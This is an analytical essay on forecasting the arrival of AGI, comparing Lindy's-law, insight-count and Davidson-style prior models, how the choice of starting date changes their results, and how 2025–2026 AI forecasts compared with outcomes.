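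Other counts in mathematics also have denominators. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 major open problems to a model and released results on 372 of them in October, a rate of 9%. The company classed 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. The rate in an earlier announcement was 45%, so the choice of problems and the amount of computing evidently matter a great deal. For future counts, ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) fixed the order of its problems on 6 October 2026 and keeps them available after someone solves them. AI methods lack this kind of forward cohort, although language models chose the order of the list and only 148 entries have a separately dated status note.

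None of these counts measures deployment. Leech and colleagues rate the practical value of one of the most important October results, about the zeros of the zeta function, as "none". The result guarantees that some algorithms work without relying on chance, but the versions that do rely on chance are already fast. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results and doesn't expect anyone to deploy the new, very slightly faster method for calculating Fourier transforms soon. He has no doubt that some of the ideas will eventually have practical value, but nobody can yet measure their deployment lags, which start in 2026.

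In the forecasting sum D + L, AI's results in mathematics are mainly evidence about D, the time until someone has the idea. If AI can solve problems that people failed to solve for more than a century, it may also find the idea that AI still lacks according to premise 1. Someone would then have to train a system on that idea, find out whether it works at full scale and get people to use it. Those steps make up L, the lag from idea to deployment, and a proof in number theory requires none of them.

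## How do these choices change an actual forecast?

Forecasters who use the sum D + L can estimate D, the wait for the idea, from dates alone. In May 2026, Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, used the number of years since the last big idea in AI to estimate the wait for the next one. The Median Group, a research group, had done something similar in 2018 with a long list of insights. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, used the age of the whole field. All of these forecasts need a starting year, so they are a good test of how much the arguments about dates matter.

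### Lindy's law and the next paradigm

Alexander used *Lindy's law*, a rule of thumb that an idea or technology will probably last about as long again as it already has. The transformer had been the newest big idea for nine years, so he expected an equally revolutionary paradigm in nine more, with a 25% chance of one within three. He dates deep learning to 2010, so he expected something as revolutionary as that in 16 years, with a 25% chance within five.

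These numbers follow from a single assumption, that today is a random moment in the gap between one paradigm and the next. Say that *t* years have passed since the last paradigm, and that this is a fraction *f* of the whole gap. The gap is then *t*/*f* years long. The wait from now is longer than *x* years if *t*/*f* is more than *t* + *x*, which happens when *f* is less than *t*/(*t* + *x*). Since *f* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the probability of that is just *t*/(*t* + *x*). So:

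chance that the next paradigm arrives within *x* years = *x*/(*t* + *x*)

This equals one quarter when *x* = *t*/3, one half when *x* = *t*, and three quarters when *x* = 3*t*, which for the transformer is 27 years.

Some people define Lindy's law by the mean instead of the median. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper about how long signals from technological civilisations might last, assumes that the *expected* remaining life is proportional to the current age. In Alexander's version the mean wait is infinite, because very long waits are likely enough to raise the average without limit. If nine years were the mean, the chance of waiting longer than *x* would be the square of *t*/(*t* + *x*). The median would then be 3.7 years, and there would be a 25% chance of a new paradigm within 17 months. So "Lindy's law suggests nine more years" could refer to the median or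 the mean, and the two forecasts are quite different.

Here is Alexander's version with different dates for the last paradigm:

| Last paradigm | Date | Median wait from 2026 | 25% chance within | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear variant of the transformer | 1991 | 35 years | 12 years | 22% |
| Deep learning | 2010 | 16 years | 5 years | 38% |
| Attention in translation | 2014 | 12 years | 4 years | 45% |
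| Transformer | 2017 | 9 years | 3 years | 53% |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback | 2022 | 4 years | 16 months | 71% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 2024 | 2 years | 8 months | 83% |

Using Schmidhuber's date for the transformer instead of Google's nearly quadruples the median wait. But if the transformer dates from 1991, then deep learning is the more recent paradigm on Alexander's list, and the count should start in 2010. The 35-year figure makes sense only if deep learning is also dated earlier, or if the question is strictly about ideas like the transformer.

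The 1991 date also changes what the forecast predicts. The rule would predict another obscure technical report, and we would have to add the years until anyone noticed it.

Alexander offers one way to choose among the other rows, by comparing the history of AI to an evolutionary tree and asking which common ancestor AGI will share with today's language models. LeCun thinks that the first AGI may still use deep learning but won't be a language model. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else. An earlier common ancestor implies a bigger missing idea and a longer wait for AGI.

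I wouldn't be fair to the rule to expect much precision from it, since its only input is one unfinished gap.

Alexander's list includes a much longer gap on which to test the rule, from the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 to deep learning in 2010. In 1970, three years into the gap, the rule would have given a median wait of three more years when the real wait was 40, and in 2009 it would have given 42 years when the real wait was one. Over any gap, the rule's median is too short in the first half and too long in the second, but it is a sensible default for a forecaster who doesn't know which half they are in.

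### Paradigms that nobody has noticed

One reader who commented on the essay at Astral Codex Ten had dropped out of an AI PhD programme in 2016, four years after AlexNet, and at the time thought deep learning was a fad. If a student in the field could miss a paradigm for that long, then "no new paradigm since 2017" means only that people haven't recognised one.

The formula can allow for the delay between a paradigm's publication and its recognition. The transformer took about two years to catch on widely. If the next paradigm takes as long, people in 2026 can be sure only that nobody published it between 2017 and 2024, a gap of seven years. Counting forward from 2024, there is a 2/(7 + 2) = 22% chance that somebody has already published it, and the median publication date is 2031. If recognition takes five years, people can be sure only of the four years to 2021, and the chance that the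 paper already exists rises to 5/(4 + 5) = 56%.

The estimates so far cover only D. Alexander thinks L will be short because the industry already has the computing power, and his conclusion depends on this assumption more than he acknowledges. He points out that a 25% chance within three to five years is about as soon as people who expect language models to become AGI think it will happen. But if the next paradigm also needs one year of development, the 25% point moves from three years to four and the median from nine to 10. If it needs five years, they move to eight and 14.

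He also considers whether the easy ideas have already been found. He argues that fields usually gain researchers fast enough to keep the time between advances roughly constant, and that AI has gained them faster than any other field. He therefore calls Lindy's law a useful upper bound on the wait. This is plausible, but it holds only if research grows faster than the problems get harder, and Lindy's law provides no evidence about either rate.

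Another of his arguments doesn't depend on Lindy's law. If scaling stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while the laboratories try proposals "they already have lying around", before progress resumes. In that case D is already negative. A critic would have to answer this argument separately, because showing that new paradigms are rare doesn't show that the next one has yet to be proposed.

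AGI could also need more than one new paradigm. If paradigms arrive at a constant but unknown rate, the chance of at least two within *x* years is the square of the chance of at least one. Counting from 2017, the chance of two is 6% within three years, 25% within nine years and 50% within about 22.

### A straight line through the insights

The Median Group's model replaces the single gap with a running count of insights, which are advances in understanding that improve a system without using more resources. The model assumes that AI progresses through these insights. According to Epoch AI's review of timeline forecasts, which has figures from 2022, the group counted discoveries at least as significant as the LSTM (long short-term memory, a 1997 network design for handling sequences) and fitted a straight line to the data since 1945. Users then guess what fraction of the insights needed for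 AGI have already been found.

The forecast depends mostly on the guess about what share of the necessary insights we already have. Suppose insights accumulated at a constant rate from zero in 1945. If half were in hand by 2018, 73 years later, the rest would take another 73 years. If 80% were, the rest would take about 18 years, and if only 10% were, 657 years.

Users who would rather not guess can choose a Pareto distribution, a power law that allows very large totals. If the distribution gives the total a 50% chance of being more than double the count so far, the model again reduces to *x*/(*t* + *x*), with *t* = 73. This is Alexander's rule, except that *t* is the age of the line instead of the age of the transformer.

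The review gives much more pessimistic results than that version would:

| Forecast from the insights model | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance by 2030 | 4% |
| Chance by 2050 | 8% |
| Chance by 2100 | 15% |
| Year by which the chance reaches 10% | 2060 |
| Median | after 3000 |

The 10% date and the median are more than 900 years apart because the distribution has an extremely heavy tail. Raising *t*/(*t* + *x*) to the power of 0.22 gives a curve close to every figure in the table, with a 10% date of 2063 and a median in the 3600s. On that curve, doubling the number of insights known in 2018 would bring only a 14% chance of AGI. The curve is only a rough guide to how the model behaves, since Epoch AI interpolated some of the values in its review.

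The choice of insights is the doubtful part. *More Insight Timelines*, a forum post that proposes similar lists for other fields, describes the Median Group's list as covering all the insights "required for current AI", going back to China's Han dynasty. The Han entry is presumably the method for solving simultaneous equations in *The Nine Chapters on the Mathematical Art*, a book compiled in that period.

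Counting insights that old makes the forecast later, because they add to the total that has to double but not to the pace since 1945. With one insight a year from 1945 to 2018 and 27 older ones, the total is 100, and doubling it takes 100 years instead of 73. Counting ancient mathematics is another form of back-dating, but on the curve above it moves the 10% date by only 16 years, from 2063 to 2079.

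A list of insights required for current AI also leaves out abandoned ideas, such as those behind expert systems that today's models don't use. This is less of a problem for measuring the pace than it sounds, because the line counts useful insights per year, and researchers produced them at that rate while also spending time on ideas that failed. The fraction is a bigger problem, because what today's AI requires may not be what AGI requires. If LeCun is right about language models, some recent entries on the list are dead ends for AGI, so useful insights have come more slowly than the line suggests and the wait is longer.

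Right truncation can also make progress look slower rather than faster. In 2018 nobody could tell which insights from the previous few years would turn out to be required, so a list made then was probably missing some. Missing recent entries flatten the end of the line and make the forecast too late.

Few people relied on the result. When Epoch AI's staff weighted the models by how much they trusted each one, the insights model got 3%, Davidson's got 28%, and Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" got half. Cotra's model estimates the computing power AGI would need by comparison with brains and evolution, so it hardly depends on the dates of past ideas.

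### When did the clock start?

Davidson asked what someone isolated since 1956 should believe in 2021 if they had learned only how much effort went into AI each year and that nobody had built AGI. He starts with Laplace's *rule of succession*, which treats every year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. The rule gives a probability of 1/2 for the first year and 1/(*n* + 2) for the next year after *n* failures. With 64 years of failure by 2020, the probability is 1/66 for the next year and 20% for the period up to 2036.

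Davidson rejected this because the same rule implies that, in 1956, there was a 91% chance of AGI within ten years. Ambitious projects seldom succeed in their first year, so Davidson lowered the first-year chance from 1/2 to a central estimate of 1/300.

In the formula, a lower first-year chance works like extra years of failure from before the clock started. Call their number β. It is 1 for Laplace's rule and 299 for a first-year chance of 1/300. After *n* real failures, the chance of failing again next year is (β + *n*)/(β + *n* + 1). The chance of failing the year after that is (β + *n* + 1)/(β + *n* + 2), and so on. When these fractions are multiplied together, each denominator cancels the next numerator, so the chance of failing for *m* years in a row is (β + *n*)/(β + *n* + *m*). That leaves:

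chance of AGI within *m* years = *m*/(β + *n* + *m*)

With β = 0, Davidson's formula is Lindy's law. Alexander's forecast is therefore the formula's result if nobody had any doubts at the start, though Alexander applied it to the next paradigm instead of AGI.

AlexNet's win in 2012 is one reasonable alternative to 1956, for someone who thinks that earlier research was too different to count. For a ten-year forecast made in 2026, the results are:

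| Clock starts | Years of failure | β = 299 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 70 | 2.6% | 12% |
| 2012 | 14 | 3.1% | 40% |

Moving the start date removes 56 years of failure in both columns. With β = 299, the denominator falls only from 379 to 323, but with β = 1 it falls from 81 to 25. Someone who expected AGI to take centuries learns little from 70 years without it, so removing 56 of those years hardly changes their forecast. Someone who expected AGI almost at once has only those years as a reason for doubt, so removing most of them changes their forecast much more.

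Davidson's own tests have the same pattern. These are the chances of AGI by 2036, as of 2020:

| Clock starts | Reason | First-year chance 1/100 | First-year chance 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable | 12% | 4.8% |
| 1956 | AI became a research field | 8.9% | 4.2% |
| 1945 | First digital computer | 8.4% | 4.1% |
| 1650 | Philosophers tried to represent reasoning with symbols | 3.3% | 2.3% |
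| 5000 BC | People have always tried to automate their work | 0.22% | 0.22% |

With Laplace's first-year chance of 1/2, starting in 1800 gives 7% and starting in 2000 gives 43%.

The last row of the table shows that even a large β doesn't protect a forecast from absurd back-dating. Davidson's remedy was to weight each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, which turns the seven thousand years before 1956 into between 139 and 220 trials. With a first-year chance of 1/300, the forecast then comes to about 3% instead of 0.22%. The same idea would help with estimating the lag of backpropagation, because a year when hardly anyone had heard of the method should count less than a year when thousands of people were using it.

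### Where past lags enter the model

In this version of the model, β is also a lag. It is the number of years from the start of the field within which AGI had a 50% chance of arriving. So the history of other technologies affects the forecast mainly through β.

Davidson thought the most relevant kind of precedent was ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is openly trying to build. Eleven examples had a median completion time of 75 years. Using that median without adjustment gives β = 75 and a ten-year chance of 6.5% in 2026. But the examples were all successes. Davidson tries to allow for the missing failures with a conservative estimate of 1/300, which gives 2.6%. That adjustment cuts the forecast by more than half, while moving the start date by 56 years changes the 2.6% by half a percentage point.

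The 1/300 figure is itself too uncertain to rely on heavily. Davidson called all the arguments for it fairly weak and said that someone could reasonably differ by a factor of three in either direction.

In Davidson's report, the definition of a trial affected the forecast more than the start date did. Counting calendar years gave a central estimate of a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Counting growth in the number of researchers gave 8%, and counting growth in the computing power behind the largest AI system gave 15%, partly because a later start makes more sense for computing. Davidson combined the three definitions, put 85% of the weight on a 1956 start and 15% on a 2000 start, and allowed a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, which gave 8% overall. Other plausible inputs gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

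A comment on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explainer of the model, objected that the model is useless because there is no clear-cut "first trial". This is a good objection to Laplace's rule. Under that rule, changing the length of a trial from a year to a month raises the chance of AGI in the first ten years from 91% to 99%. Davidson avoids the problem by fixing the chance over a longer period, such as 10% in the first 20 years. The length of a trial then makes little difference.

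The assumption of a constant chance is harder to defend, and Davidson concedes it is unrealistic. Davidson also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These gave much lower chances in the early years, but after a few decades their estimates were within a factor of two of the simple model's, because they contain no information about how many steps remain. The whole approach leaves out that information. It treats 2026 as the seventieth year without AGI and does not account for anything AI learned to do in the meantime.

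### How such forecasts have fared

A forecast of 8% by 2036 is hard to prove wrong, whatever happens, but some of its inputs are easier to check. For one of the computing estimates, Davidson used a conservative assumption that the most expensive training run by 2036 would cost $100 million, and an aggressive one of $100 billion. With the other inputs at their central values, these gave chances of about 7% and 13%. In 2023, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, said GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, so the conservative assumption proved too low about two years after Davidson made it.

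Another input was the rate at which mathematicians settle notable conjectures, which is about a 1 in 170 chance per year for each open conjecture. At that rate, we would expect about 0.3 settled problems in a list of 100 over six months. In the six months to early December 2026, 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems were settled. The historical rate comes from a different list of problems, and Davidson considered this the least informative of the precedents. Still, the rate was based on decent data and turned out to be too low by a factor of about a hundred.

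In 2022, forecasts based on history already predicted much later dates than most forecasts based on judgement. In Epoch AI's review, the weighted average of the history-based models gave an 8% chance of transformative AI or AGI by 2030 and a median arrival date of 2089. The average of the judgement-based forecasts, which came from surveys, prediction sites and individuals, gave 25% and 2045. Davidson's model and the insights model both had medians after 2100. The forecasters were not all predicting the same event, so only the size of the gap is informative.

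Forecasts from 2025 are a better test because many of the dates they predicted for have already passed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of these forecasts in October and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were among the furthest off. AI researchers did better but still underestimated the pace, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

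| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
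| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts on both tests were more optimistic than most, but still far too low. The researchers' estimate for mathematics, made less than two years before the event, was 28 years too late. A forecast based on past lags would have had trouble doing better, because the record of earlier AI ideas gave no reason to expect the event in 2026 rather than 2046.

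Todd attributes the misses partly to the choice of starting date. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or fall back to the older trend, and Todd often forecast a point halfway between the two. Someone who had started the trend line in 2024 would have done better, but would have risked reading too much into a few months of data. Forecasters who extrapolate from recent progress therefore also have to choose a starting date, though they find out within a year or two whether they chose well.

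Some forecasts were accurate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median answer in one survey was 40% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. The same survey was close on most other tests and clearly too low on only one, a set of hacking tasks called Cybench, where the forecast was 62% and models reached 82%. So some people forecast 2025 well with the methods available, and the biggest surprises came in 2026.

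Detailed models of AI progress have a similar dating problem. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that improvements to the group's model since April 2025 had moved its median date for the full automation of coding by roughly three to five years, more than all the new evidence from the same eight months had. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, has still been among the more accurate forecasts. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved at 70–90% of the speed the scenario described.

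Forecasters made large errors about what AI would be able to do, but their forecasts of how quickly those abilities would change the economy have held up so far. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in yearly revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.
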